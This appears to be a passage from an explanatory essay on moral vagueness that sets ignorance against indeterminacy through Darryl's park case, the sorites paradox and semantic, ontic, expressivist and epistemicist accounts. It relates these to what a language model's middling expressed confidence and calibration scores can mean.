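# Moral indeterminacy and moral ignorance: what a language model's middling confidence should mean

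## What is the difference between not knowing a moral answer and there being none?

Some moral questions are hard because people do not know the answer, and others may be hard because there is no answer. Philosophers have studied this difference mainly in work on moral vagueness. It also matters for language models. If a model is 50% confident that an act is permissible, one cannot tell from that figure alone whether the answer is unknown or does not exist.

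Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a case called Diversions. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may take his attention off her for one second, but not for five minutes. Whether he may do so for 30, 31 or 32 seconds depends largely on details such as how many other adults are in the park and how mature the child is. But even if all the details were known, it seems that nobody could say exactly how many seconds is the most he may take.

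Thirty seconds looks like a borderline case of "permissible", one where the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, and moral vagueness is vagueness in moral terms. Schoenfield uses "borderline case" neutrally, so calling 30 seconds borderline leaves open why there is no clear verdict. One possible reason is indeterminacy, meaning that nothing settles whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Another is ignorance, meaning that the question has an answer but people don't know it.

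Not knowing a moral answer is easy to confuse with there being none, because in both cases nobody knows whether the diversion is permissible. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) quotes the philosopher Robert Williams as saying that many philosophers, whatever else they think about indefiniteness, will accept that when a claim is indefinite, one knows neither the claim nor its negation. Failing to find an answer therefore doesn't show whether there is one.

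Adding that the failure is permanent does not help much either, because a question that nobody could ever answer might still have an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* separates relative borderline cases, which one method of inquiry leaves open and another might settle, from absolute ones, which no method could settle. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to someone judging by eye and a clear case once his mother has worked out his body mass index. A bystander's doubt about whether Darryl looked away for ten seconds or forty is relative in this way, since a stopwatch would remove it. If 30 seconds is an absolute borderline case, neither a stopwatch nor any other method could settle it.

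Some moral theories imply that Diversions contains no borderline cases. Schoenfield mentions a version of utilitarianism on which one must always produce the most pleasure possible, with no vagueness about which outcomes do so. On that theory every diversion, however long, is either plainly required or plainly wrong. A theory that only ranks acts as better or worse, without on/off terms like "permissible", would avoid the problem too. Most moral theories have neither feature. Vagueness also doesn't always require a scale such as time, as Dougherty's other kind of example, the cluster concept, shows. If a morally responsible agent is typically rational, self-governing and able to act on moral considerations, someone with only two of these traits may be a borderline case.

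### From one second to five minutes

Vagueness along a scale leads to a paradox, usually credited to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. It is called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to make one, so a million grains are not a heap either. For Darryl, the argument goes as follows.

1. It is permissible for Darryl to look away for 1 second.
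2. For any number *n*, if it is permissible for him to look away for *n* seconds, it is permissible for him to look away for *n* + 1 seconds.
3. Therefore, it is permissible for him to look away for 300 seconds.

Applying premise 2 repeatedly takes us from 1 second to 2, from 2 to 3, and after 299 steps to five minutes. Each step uses ordinary logic. The conclusion is false, so either a premise or the logic must be wrong.

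The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three requirements for an argument of this kind: the series must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the term applies (here, duration), neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the term must be true of the first member and false of the last. Premise 2 is appealing because of what philosophers call tolerance. A single second seems too small to turn a permissible lapse into an impermissible one. The argument also works in reverse. If 300 seconds is too long, and subtracting one second never makes an impermissible lapse permissible, then Darryl may not look away even for one second.

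The obvious reply is that premise 2 must be false, and there is independent reason to think so, since it implies that if 1 second is permissible, 300 seconds are too. But if 1 second is permissible and 300 seconds are not, there is a smallest impermissible number of seconds, *k*. Then *k* − 1 seconds are permissible and *k* seconds are not, which is the sharp line that seemed absurd. A competent speaker apparently both must and must not draw a line in the series. Theories of vagueness are largely attempts to explain what has gone wrong here, and they differ over whether the line exists.

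### Missing facts and missing moral knowledge

Before comparing ignorance with indeterminacy, we need to separate ignorance of empirical facts from ignorance of moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses "moral uncertainty" only for uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, not for uncertainty about morally relevant facts. Its main example of factual uncertainty is a physician, Jill, choosing among three drugs. Drug A will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She is unsure about pharmacology, not about her values. By contrast, someone who can save five people by killing one may know exactly what will happen either way but be evenly split between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely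 forbids killing the innocent, in which case no further fact about the situation would help.

A passer-by who saw Darryl looking at his phone in the park may not know how long he looked, which is factual ignorance. Another passer-by timed him at 20 seconds but is undecided between two views of parenthood, one that lets parents weigh small risks against their own needs and one that forbids any avoidable risk to a child. This is moral ignorance. Telling the two kinds of ignorance apart takes some care. How likely a toddler is to come to harm in 30 unwatched seconds is a factual question, even though people mostly ask it when they want a moral verdict.

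Someone with the stopwatch, the accident statistics and the correct view of parenthood might still not know whether looking away for 30 seconds is permissible, if the correct view amounts to something like "a parent may look away briefly". The question left unanswered would then be a borderline case in the proper sense.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

Several other things, including ambiguity, can make a moral question look as if it had no answer. A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, and vague when a single meaning has unclear limits. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with a nineteenth-century lawsuit in New York. An inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil, and the defendant replied that whales are mammals. The court ruled for the inspector, using the colloquial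 sense of "fish" that includes sea creatures generally. Whether whale oil counts as fish oil is easy to answer once the parties say which sense of "fish" they mean.

Clarifying which sense of a word is meant does not remove vagueness. A speaker can make clear that "child" meant "immature offspring" and not "offspring of any age", since the word already has both senses, but cannot make it literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that a word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after one has chosen emotional harm, some cases will still be borderline. The same is true of the question about Darryl, "May he look away?" It could be about law or morality, and "look away" could mean taking his eyes off the child or ceasing to listen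 for her as well. Settling both points leaves the 30-second case as unclear as before.

Disagreement is distinct from both ignorance and indeterminacy. People may give opposite verdicts because they disagree about non-moral facts, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, or because some of them are partial or ideological. In either case, one side may be wrong. Conversely, people who recognise a case as borderline need not disagree. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* gives the example of Cornelius, a one-year-old cat. Two people who both think it vague whether Cornelius is a kitten do not agree that he is one, but neither holds anything that the other denies.

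The difference affects how we should classify the standard moral dilemmas. List and colleagues offer trolley problems, in which a theory that judges acts by their consequences and a theory of duties give opposite verdicts, as an example of discourse in which moral truth "may seem indeterminate". They need the words "may seem" because a philosopher who believes that one of the two theories is correct will describe the same conflict as moral ignorance, or as somebody's mistake. A clash of theories is evidence of indeterminacy only for someone who has a further reason to think that neither theory is uniquely right.

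### Three accounts of borderline cases

On the semantic account, people's use of the word "permissible" doesn't settle its exact meaning. A cut-off at 25 seconds and a cut-off at 35 both fit all the ways speakers have used the word, and nothing else makes either one the correct meaning. A 30-second diversion is therefore neither determinately permissible nor determinately impermissible.

On the ontic account, which Dougherty calls metaphysical, the vagueness is in how things are, not in how people describe them. Schoenfield borrows a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, under which vagueness is ontic if it would remain among people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

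On the epistemic account, there is a last permissible second, so the question about 30 seconds has a yes-or-no answer. Its strongest form, epistemicism, adds that nobody can find out where the boundary lies.

The semantic and ontic accounts both treat Darryl's 30 seconds as indeterminate, whereas epistemicism treats it as a matter of ignorance, though ignorance that watching the park more closely would not remove. The same account need not apply to every word, and Dougherty notes that someone might explain the vagueness of "kitten" semantically and that of "feline" metaphysically. Which account suits "permissible" remains in dispute.

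### Credence, calibration and expressed confidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Researchers cannot directly observe a language model's credences, if it has any, so they work with expressed confidence, the certainty the model conveys in its output. They measure it in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

Mild vocabulary in a model's moral judgments is a poor guide to its doubt. A model hedges its verdict when it writes "this seems reasonable", but not when it writes "this is reasonable". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) checked 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" in models' explanations of moral judgments. About two thirds asserted a verdict, the rest were attributions like "It's reasonable to feel upset", and none was a true hedge.

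A prompt can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct, and compared this stated probability with token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer can therefore serve as a measure of confidence in it. This measure depended heavily on the preceding text. Across five models and four sets of factual questions, it averaged 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had produced them.

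The remaining method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reasons that a confident model should answer consistently, which can be checked without access to its internal probabilities. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Methods can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one, and averaged the confidence figures that came with it.

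The standard way to check a model's confidence on factual questions is to compare it with the model's accuracy. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within one year, their confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability, from actuarial tables, was 9.6%.

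The check requires an answer key. *Position* (2026) states that a model cannot compute its own accuracy, and that someone has to supply the correct answers from outside. People may dispute the key for a moral question, but an indeterminate question has no correct answer to dispute. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct option, so if "Is a 30-second diversion permissible?" is indeterminate, a model's "yes" or "no" cannot be scored for accuracy.

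### Two meanings of 50%

Even people often say "50%" without meaning it as an estimate. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) attributes the surplus of 50s in surveys to people's use of the phrase "fifty-fifty" to convey that they are uncertain. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and indicated whether each figure was a good estimate or whether they did not know. They were more likely to indicate that they did not know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another figure.

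Vagueness can produce the same number even when no fact is missing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Vagueness* models "tall" with a threshold that varies around 180 cm. A man of exactly 180 cm has a one-half probability of exceeding the threshold, even though we know his height to the centimetre. A similar threshold for diversions, varying around 30 seconds, would assign 50% to Darryl's half-minute.

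Repeated sampling does not remove the difficulty. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) scores a model's decisiveness by a formula that, for a single version of a case, is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that end in a given verdict. The score is 1 if the verdict is always the same and 0 if it splits evenly, which the paper describes as "effectively a coin flip". That description may fit a model with no stable view of the case, but a model that consistently treated 30 seconds as borderline could also split evenly and score 0 if it had to choose between "yes" and "no" each time.

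Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, make the general objection that probabilities forced to sum to one fail to distinguish ignorance from vagueness. The problem is easy to see with a single figure. Suppose a model gives 50% to the claim that Darryl's diversion was permissible. Perhaps the only witness cannot say whether he looked away for five seconds or four minutes, in which case camera footage would move the figure towards 0 or 1. Perhaps the time is known but two moral views seem equally plausible and give opposite verdicts, in which case a good argument for one of them would move the figure. Or perhaps he looked away for 30 seconds, the facts and the competing moral views are not in doubt, and the case is borderline. If it is also indeterminate, there is no answer for footage or argument to reveal.

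## If a moral case has no determinate answer, does that come from our words or from morality itself?

The semantic account of vagueness works well for colours. Schoenfield gives the example of Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose colour is borderline. Someone may examine the apple, measure the light it reflects and still not know whether it is red. The semantic account explains why this troubles nobody. After the measurements, the only thing left to find out is how people use the word "red". Moral cases seem different. People who know all the facts can still agonise over whether an act is permissible, and they do not think their question is about a word.

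Schoenfield argues that robust moral realists cannot accept the semantic account. Robust moral realism is the view that moral truths are necessary and don't depend on how anyone thinks or speaks, because moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world. Schoenfield argues that if this view is true and there is any moral vagueness, that vagueness is ontic.

Schoenfield argues by elimination, mostly against the semantic account. Schoenfield also rejects epistemicism, because the usual explanations of why nobody can find the boundary do not carry over to moral words. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, holds that recent arguments of this kind fail. Schoenfield admits that the argument might not rule out some mixed view, on which vagueness comes partly from language and partly from ignorance.

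Schoenfield argues by eliminating the rivals of ontic vagueness and offers no defence of ontic vagueness itself. Philosophers who think that the idea of a vague world makes no sense can therefore accept every step of the argument and conclude that robust realism is false, or that there is no moral vagueness. Schoenfield finds robust realism plausible and ontic vagueness untroubling, and so concludes that moral vagueness is ontic.

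### Barnes's test

To test for vagueness in the world, Barnes imagines all-knowing speakers of a perfect language, which contains all and only the predicates needed to describe fundamental reality completely and accurately. Anything these speakers still find vague can't be due to ignorance or imprecise words, so the vagueness must come from the world.

The perfect language presumably would not include "bald", because one could describe a scalp hair by hair and leave nothing out. But if moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, as robust realists hold, a description without moral words like "permissible" would omit how things are morally, so the perfect language must contain some moral words. A robust realist who favours the semantic account therefore has to hold that these words, unlike ours, would have exact limits.

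Whether we can defend that position depends on how moral words get their meaning, particularly on how much it matters which acts people happen to apply them to.

### If small changes in usage change the meaning

Schoenfield imagines a community called Liberal, which differs from ours only in using the word "permissible" slightly more freely. Its members call 50-second diversions in cases like Darryl's permissible without hesitation, whereas we, let us suppose, call them impermissible. Every semantic account is either *shifty* or *rigid*. On a shifty view, the sentence "A 50-second diversion is permissible" is true when a member of Liberal says it, because small differences in usage change what "permissible" refers to. On a rigid view it is false, because the word keeps its reference through such differences.

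On a shifty view, looking away for 50 seconds is wrong for parents in Liberal as well as for parents here. People in Liberal just use the word "permissible" for something slightly different from permissibility. A realist can therefore hold a shifty view without contradiction, and the difficulty appears only when somebody has to decide what to do.

In a case Schoenfield imagines, Cheryl is pregnant, and she and her partner would prefer not to have the child because they would miss a holiday with friends. Schoenfield supposes that an abortion for this reason is permissible after one day and impermissible after nine months. At 150 days, the couple agonise over it. A linguistic anthropologist then gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are expert philosophers of language, find that this usage fits only those sharpenings of the word (admissible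 ways of making it precise) on which an abortion at 150 days is permissible. They are relieved that the abortion is permissible.

On a shifty view, the couple's reasoning is sound. Schoenfield finds it absurd, especially for a realist, who thinks that moral truth does not depend on how people talk. The same procedure would be sensible for finding out whether a man is bald, though. If many people call an abortion permissible, that may be some evidence that it is, provided they are good judges of such matters. But the couple are not treating the survey as advice. On a shifty view, it would bear on the question even if the respondents were terrible judges, because their usage helps to fix what the question is about.

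One reply is that linguistic data could never resolve a moral indeterminacy. On the semantic account, if the abortion at 150 days is indeterminate, that is because usage leaves it open, and a more thorough survey would only confirm this. The reply is correct, but it does not apply to Cheryl, because she starts without knowing whether the abortion is determinately permissible (that is, settled as permissible), determinately impermissible or neither. She learns from the folders that it was determinately permissible all along. If the data had been less clear, she would have learned from a survey that her moral question had no answer, and it is hardly more credible that a survey could show her that.

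*Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* (Wen 2024) describes two ways of stating the assumption behind the anthropologist story. In one, which Wen draws from Hawthorne, the assumption is that someone who learns which property a word picks out thereby learns whether a given act has that property. This is false in general, since a person can know what "poisonous" means without knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous. But the assumption seems harmless for a series of cases ordered along a known scale, such as Cheryl's. The candidate meanings she is choosing between differ mainly in their cutoff day, and she knows what day it is.

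According to the other, the story assumes that data about usage are enough to fix what a word refers to. Wen rejects this, arguing that usage only partly determines a word's meaning. Wen compares this to global warming, which human activity influences even though people have little control over how far the temperature will rise. If the meaning of "permissible" depends partly on things other than usage, a survey of usage alone will not reveal it.

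Wen builds a shifty account on this idea. On this account, statements about borderline acts lack a truth value because they are true on some sharpenings and false on others. To explain how reference moves, Wen borrows a theory of names from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Speakers associate a name with a stock of information, and the name refers to the dominant source of that information. "Madagascar" once named a part of the African mainland. After Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors, people began to associate the name with an island, and eventually it came to refer to the island. Wen suggests that "permissible" works similarly. Each speaker who makes the word precise in some way adds a description to the common stock, such as "applies to abortion at 150 days", and when the stock has changed enough, the word's reference changes too, in a way nobody can control or predict.

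Lack of control over meaning does not answer Schoenfield's argument, however. Nobody controlled what happened to "Madagascar", yet historians can work out from records of usage that the name now refers to the island. Similarly, Cheryl only needs to work out what "permissible" means after its meaning has been settled. If factors besides usage help settle it, the anthropologist can put those in the folders too. A factor that is itself moral would help answer Schoenfield, because Cheryl could not then know the meaning without some moral knowledge, but Evans's theory does not supply one.

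Wen does not claim to have satisfied robust realists, and expects them to find the account hard to accept. Wen offers it instead to minimal realists, who hold that some moral statements are true but not that moral properties have the same standing in reality as ordinary non-moral ones. For a minimal realist, "It is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "Genocide is wrong". This position is coherent, but it requires giving up the robust realism from which Schoenfield's argument starts. The anthropologist's visit also remains strange, because a minimal realist who accepts a shifty view has to say that we and the members of Liberal do not disagree about 50-second diversions, since we mean different things by "permissible". That is hard to believe of two communities that use the word for the same purpose and blame each other's parents.

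### If they do not

A robust realist who rejects shifty views must hold that "permissible" refers to the same thing in Liberal as here. This needs explaining, because most vague words don't work that way. If a community called more people bald than we do, its word "bald" would apply to more people. Schoenfield considers two explanations.

One is reference magnetism, an idea that Schoenfield takes from David Lewis. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they correspond to real divisions in the world. A word can refer to a property because that property is natural, even if people's usage doesn't quite fit it. People who sometimes misapplied the word "electron" would still be talking about electrons. If permissibility is a natural property, our word and Liberal's could both refer to it.

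If there is only one such property, the explanation rules out vagueness, because a word that refers to one precise property has an exact cut-off. Vagueness therefore requires several equally natural candidates. I will call them P30, P31, ..., P40, after the cut-off each one sets in Darryl's case, in seconds. The next question is whether usage can narrow the list.

If usage can narrow the list, a community whose usage excludes diversions of more than 35 seconds will mean something different by "permissible" from a community whose usage includes all diversions up to 35 seconds, and the view becomes shifty again. If usage cannot narrow the list, then even if everybody always refused to call a 40-second diversion permissible, it would still be indeterminate whether the word applied to it. If unanimous and unhesitating usage cannot make the word precise, it is hard to see how speakers of a perfect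 language could, and by Barnes's test the vagueness is ontic. Schoenfield adds that nobody has thought that magnetism works like this. It is supposed to draw words from less natural properties towards more natural ones, not to keep a word indeterminate among equally natural properties against everybody's usage.

The other explanation is conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's meaning depends on its role in reasoning. Ralph Wedgwood has developed a version for "better than". On his account, someone who accepts "It is better for me to do *x* than *y*" goes on to prefer *x*, and "better than" refers to whatever relation makes that step correct. Communities can differ a little over which acts they call better and still reason with the word in the same way, so its reference does not change. If this is right, Cheryl could not settle her question with survey data. She would need a philosopher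 to tell her which property best fits the role, and it is not strange for that kind of philosophical information to bear on a moral decision.

Schoenfield uses a series of amputations to ask where vagueness could come from on such a view. It is wrong to cut off someone's arm to save one other person's life and permissible to do it to save a billion, with no obvious number in between at which this changes. It may be unsettled which rules of reasoning define "better than", for instance whether they take account of the agent's ignorance, but settling that would not fix the number at which this changes. So it must be indeterminate which relation makes the rules correct.

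1. A robust realist who accepts conceptual role semantics should hold that a perfect language contains words for the properties and relations that make the rules of practical reasoning correct.
2. If it is indeterminate which properties and relations those are, the words for them in the perfect language will lack exact limits.
3. Therefore vagueness would remain in the perfect language, and by Barnes's test it is ontic.

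Schoenfield grants that such a view is also semantic, since what our moral words refer to really is unsettled, but it is unsettled because the world does not settle it.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, disputes the last part of this argument. Sud agrees that moral words keep their reference through small changes in usage, and that magnetism cannot accommodate both this stability and semantic vagueness. If several candidate referents are tied and usage has any influence, the slightest change in usage will break the tie. Conceptual role semantics avoids this problem because, on Sud's version, a word's reference doesn't depend on which acts people apply it to. "Wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "That act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it. So a community that is more permissive about amputations, but blames people for what it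 calls wrong just as we do, means the same thing by "wrong" as we do.

To explain how "wrong" could be vague, Sud supposes that there are two precise properties, wrong1 and wrong2, and that cutting off a bystander's arm to save five people is wrong1 but not wrong2. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for acts with one of these properties should be determinately more rational than blaming them for acts with the other. Either the two are equally rational, a possibility that Schoenfield does not consider for conceptual roles, or it is indeterminate which is more rational, perhaps only because "blame" and "rational" are also vague. In both cases it is unsettled which property "wrong" refers to, although both properties are precise.

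Sud must still deal with the perfect language, and does so by correcting the test. Suppose somebody introduces the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulates that one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, without saying which is which. Both words refer to fundamental properties, yet it is indeterminate whether a given electron is an elecuark. Nobody would infer that there is vagueness in physics, because the indeterminacy comes entirely from a careless stipulation. Sud concludes that the test should be restricted to languages in which every word has a settled reference. It should also allow artificial languages that no one could speak, since human limits on drawing fine distinctions don't affect whether the world is vague.

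With the test corrected, Schoenfield's second step no longer yields the conclusion. It shows at most that any moral language that gets its meaning the way English does will have words with unsettled reference. An artificial language with separate names for wrong1 and wrong2 would have no such words, and could describe moral reality completely and without vagueness. Sud adds that even if the perfect language had to be one that people could speak, its moral words need not play the same role as ours. Its speakers might blame people very slightly more for acts that are wrong2 than for acts that are only wrong1, which would give each word its own precise role.

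Sud's correction seems right. Barnes's test is meant to separate vagueness in the world from vagueness in representation, and a test that "elecuark" passes does not do that. Sud reports that Barnes's later formulations drop the imagery of speakers and exclude indeterminacy that comes from imprecise language. So the argument against shifty views still holds for robust realists, and the argument against reference magnetism still holds too, but the step from conceptual roles to ontic vagueness fails.

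This matters beyond the morality of parenting. Sud points out that "conscious" and "person" also seem to keep their reference when usage changes slightly and to have borderline cases. If that combination were enough for ontic vagueness, there would be vagueness in the world itself about which beings are conscious.

### The price of precise moral properties

Sud's realist holds that wrongness itself is never vague, and that "wrong" is vague only because its reference is unsettled. This requires a large number of precise moral properties that the word could refer to. In Darryl's case, one property would draw the line at 30 seconds, another at 31 and another at 32, all of them real and none of them privileged. Sud says that these properties might all be fundamental, or might all depend on a few fundamental moral properties that nobody has discovered yet, and admits that neither option may look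 attractive.

Sud sets this problem aside because it faces every realist who favours a semantic account, whether or not moral words keep their reference. That is a fair reply to Schoenfield, but it leaves the realist with a peculiar picture of what Cheryl is agonising over. If she knew everything, she would know that the abortion has some of the precise wrongness properties and lacks others, and she would have nothing further to learn. Her question would be about as deep as the question about the apple, except that no survey could answer it.

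Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* (2014) had already posed a dilemma for non-naturalists over whether moral properties are vague or precise. Non-naturalists are realists who hold that moral properties are objective, give people reasons for action and cannot be reduced to natural properties such as causing pain. They have a motive for accepting vagueness because it helps them answer a common objection to realism, that moral disagreements persist even among thoughtful people. Some non-naturalists, including Russ Shafer-Landau, answer that certain disputes persist because the question has no determinate answer. Constantinescu argues that they cannot rely on this answer.

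In the example, a psychotherapist named Abe has promised to spend Saturday with his family when a distressed patient calls. It is clearly permissible for Abe to spend one hour with the patient and clearly impermissible to spend eight. If two hours is a borderline case of "permissible", then either the property of permissibility is vague, or it is sharp and the vagueness has some other source.

Suppose a moral property such as permissibility is vague. On one view, speakers' conventions partly make up the property, at least in borderline cases, so it is no longer objective. On the alternative, ontic view, a vague property covers a range of precise ones, as "blue" covers many shades, and the range has no exact limits. Constantinescu argues that being permissible would then always coincide with having one or another of a long list of precise properties, which makes it look reducible to them.

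This half of the dilemma is the weaker one. Whether coinciding with a list of properties amounts to reduction depends on what "reduction" means, as Constantinescu acknowledges, and the properties on the list might themselves be irreducibly moral. Besides, Schoenfield is not committed to any particular theory of vague properties. A non-naturalist could accept ontic vagueness and reject the comparison with shades of blue. So Constantinescu has not ruled out the position that Schoenfield's argument leads to, although anyone who adopts it still needs to explain what a vague moral property is.

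Suppose instead that moral properties are sharp. They might be maximally specific, such as being courageous in exactly the way that one person was on one occasion. But then something must group them together. Saving a baby from drowning and defending a friend from attackers have little in common physically, and the natural way to group them is to say that both are courageous, which brings back the general, vague property. Or there might be many slightly different permissibility properties, with nothing to settle which of them "permissible" refers to. Sud's realist accepts this view, but Constantinescu doubts that a non-naturalist can explain why moral reality would contain so many properties. The remaining option is epistemicism, the view that there is a single sharp boundary that nobody can find.

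A robust realist can still accept the semantic account, but only by appealing to conceptual roles and a great many precise moral properties. How much that counts against the account depends on whether one finds it harder to believe that moral reality is vague or that it contains so many properties. Constantinescu thinks the solution is to do without moral properties altogether, and suggests that philosophers who explain morality by people's attitudes could treat a borderline case as one that rightly leaves people torn.

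### A difficulty for expressivists

Expressivists hold that moral judgments are attitudes rather than descriptions. On their view, someone who says that stealing is wrong is expressing disapproval of stealing, or some similar practical attitude. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, argues that vagueness gives expressivists a problem of their own, even though they do not begin by assuming any moral properties that could be vague.

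Philosophers of vagueness disagree about the status of a sentence such as "It is wrong for Darryl to look away for 30 seconds". Some hold that it is neither true nor false. Others hold that it is true to some degree, that it has a truth value nobody can know, that it is indeterminate which truth value it has, or that it is both true and false. They agree that it differs in one of these ways from a sentence about a clear case. If moral sentences had no truth values at all, as some early relatives of expressivism implied, they could not differ from one another in any of these ways.

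Most expressivists now allow that moral sentences can be true, and they explain this by deflationism about truth. On this view, to call "Stealing is wrong" true is just to say that stealing is wrong, and to call it false is just to say that stealing is not wrong. This works for clear cases but makes borderline ones harder to explain. Suppose "It is wrong for Darryl to look away for 30 seconds" is neither true nor false. Since the sentence is not true, it is not wrong for him to look away. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition. Appealing to degrees of truth doesn't help either. On a deflationary reading, "It is true to degree 0.5 that this is permissible" would mean that the act is permissible to degree 0.5, and permissibility does not come in degrees.

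Expressivists also cannot simply adopt one of the standard accounts of indeterminacy. The semantic account requires several candidates for the set of acts that "wrong" applies to, but expressivists explain the meaning of "wrong" by the attitude it expresses. Using several candidate attitudes instead, such as slightly different strengths of disapproval, would not explain how it could be indeterminate whether an act is wrong at all, because even mild disapproval of an act seems to be enough for thinking it somewhat wrong.

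The ontic account is hard for expressivists to use because it requires a world with indeterminate moral features, and they start from a world with no moral features at all. They may later be able to justify talking about moral facts, but then "The moral facts are indeterminate here" means no more than "It is indeterminate whether this is wrong", which is the sentence they were trying to explain. Expressivists also have trouble with unknowable moral truths. They usually explain the thought "I may be mistaken about this" as the thought that I might change my mind if I were better informed or more coherent, which leaves no obvious room for a truth that no such improvement could reveal.

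To solve the problem, Gamester first asks what it is to *think* that a moral matter is indeterminate, rather than what it is for the matter to be indeterminate. On Gamester's account, it is to think that, given the correct moral principles, the descriptive facts do not warrant a verdict either way.

The answer separates indeterminacy from both kinds of ignorance. In one of Gamester's examples, Batman knows it is wrong for the Joker to press a button if and only if the button is connected to explosives, but he doesn't know whether it is. Batman has no warrant for a verdict, but the facts warrant one, since the button either is connected or is not. In another example, Fran is confident that Darryl may look away for 30 seconds, because she believes the freedom children gain when nobody is watching outweighs any added risk. Someone who thinks the case is indeterminate need not dispute any of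 Fran's facts. They think her moral principles are mistaken and the correct ones give no verdict. Calling a moral case indeterminate is therefore a moral judgment, and someone can be wrong about it for moral reasons.

Gamester then proposes a general theory of when such judgments are correct. For an expressivist, moral inquiry consists in trying to improve one's outlook by standards one accepts, for example by learning more facts or removing inconsistencies. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further improvement. On this theory, it is determinately the case that *p* if and only if *p* is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach through such inquiry. A matter is indeterminate when neither *p* nor its negation meets this condition. This can happen because no verdict ever becomes stable, as one might expect for Darryl's 30 seconds, or because different reasonable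 inquirers would reach opposite stable verdicts.

This theory lets expressivists accommodate several of the standard views about truth. For instance, they can say that a moral sentence is true when things are determinately as it states, false when its negation is determinately the case, and otherwise neither. If they say this, they give up simple deflationism. Gamester thinks that most ways of accommodating moral vagueness will require giving it up. If so, moral vagueness, which expressivists have paid little attention to, may force them to revise what they say about truth in general.

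The theory meets the challenge, but it also implies that a moral question has no determinate answer if no reasonable inquirer could reach one. A robust realist would reject this implication. Gamester regards it as an advantage, since it is unclear what an expressivist could mean by a moral truth that no reasonable inquirer could reach.

Gamester's treatment of disagreement is more contentious. Suppose that reasonable people would remain divided over whether it is wrong to eat meat, no matter how much they learned or how carefully they reasoned. A robust realist can say that one side is mistaken. On Gamester's theory the question has no determinate answer, and if there are many such disputes, indeterminacy extends far beyond cases like Darryl's. Gamester replies that one can always adopt a stricter standard for who counts as reasonable, but leaves open what that standard should be. Until someone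 specifies it, we cannot tell from the theory how much of morality is indeterminate.

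## Could every borderline moral case have an answer that nobody can know?

Gamester's theory makes the answer to a moral question depend on what reasonable people could find out. Epistemicists reject that dependence, holding that Darryl's case has a last permissible second and that nobody can discover which one it is. The idea has a precedent in ethics. Samuel Clarke, writing in 1704 and 1705, thought right and wrong differ as completely as white and black, but he compared a few hard cases to two colours that blend so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot tell where one ends. Dougherty takes Clarke to mean that the line exists and that people sometimes fail to see it.

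Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says epistemicists must make it credible that vague words have sharp boundaries and explain why nobody can locate them. Timothy Williamson, who has done most to popularise the view, attempts both.

### A boundary that usage would move

Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and science, includes the law of excluded middle: for any claim *p*, either *p* or not *p*. So every diversion is either permissible or not permissible, which leads to the sharp line that seemed absurd in the sorites paradox. Williamson accepts the line, so he can apply classical logic to vague words unchanged.

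Schoenfield quotes Williamson's explanation of why nobody can know where the boundary is. If "bald" in fact applies to people with fewer than 3,832 hairs on their scalp, someone who happens to believe this has a true belief but not knowledge. People could easily have used "bald" slightly differently, so that the limit was 3,831, and the same person would then have said the same words and been wrong. Similarly, someone who correctly guesses that Darryl's limit is 34 seconds does not know it, because a slightly stricter use of "permissible" would have made the limit 33. The ignorance also extends to cases near the limit. Constantinescu describes Williamson's "buffer zone" of cases where a claim is true but too close to being false for anyone to know it.

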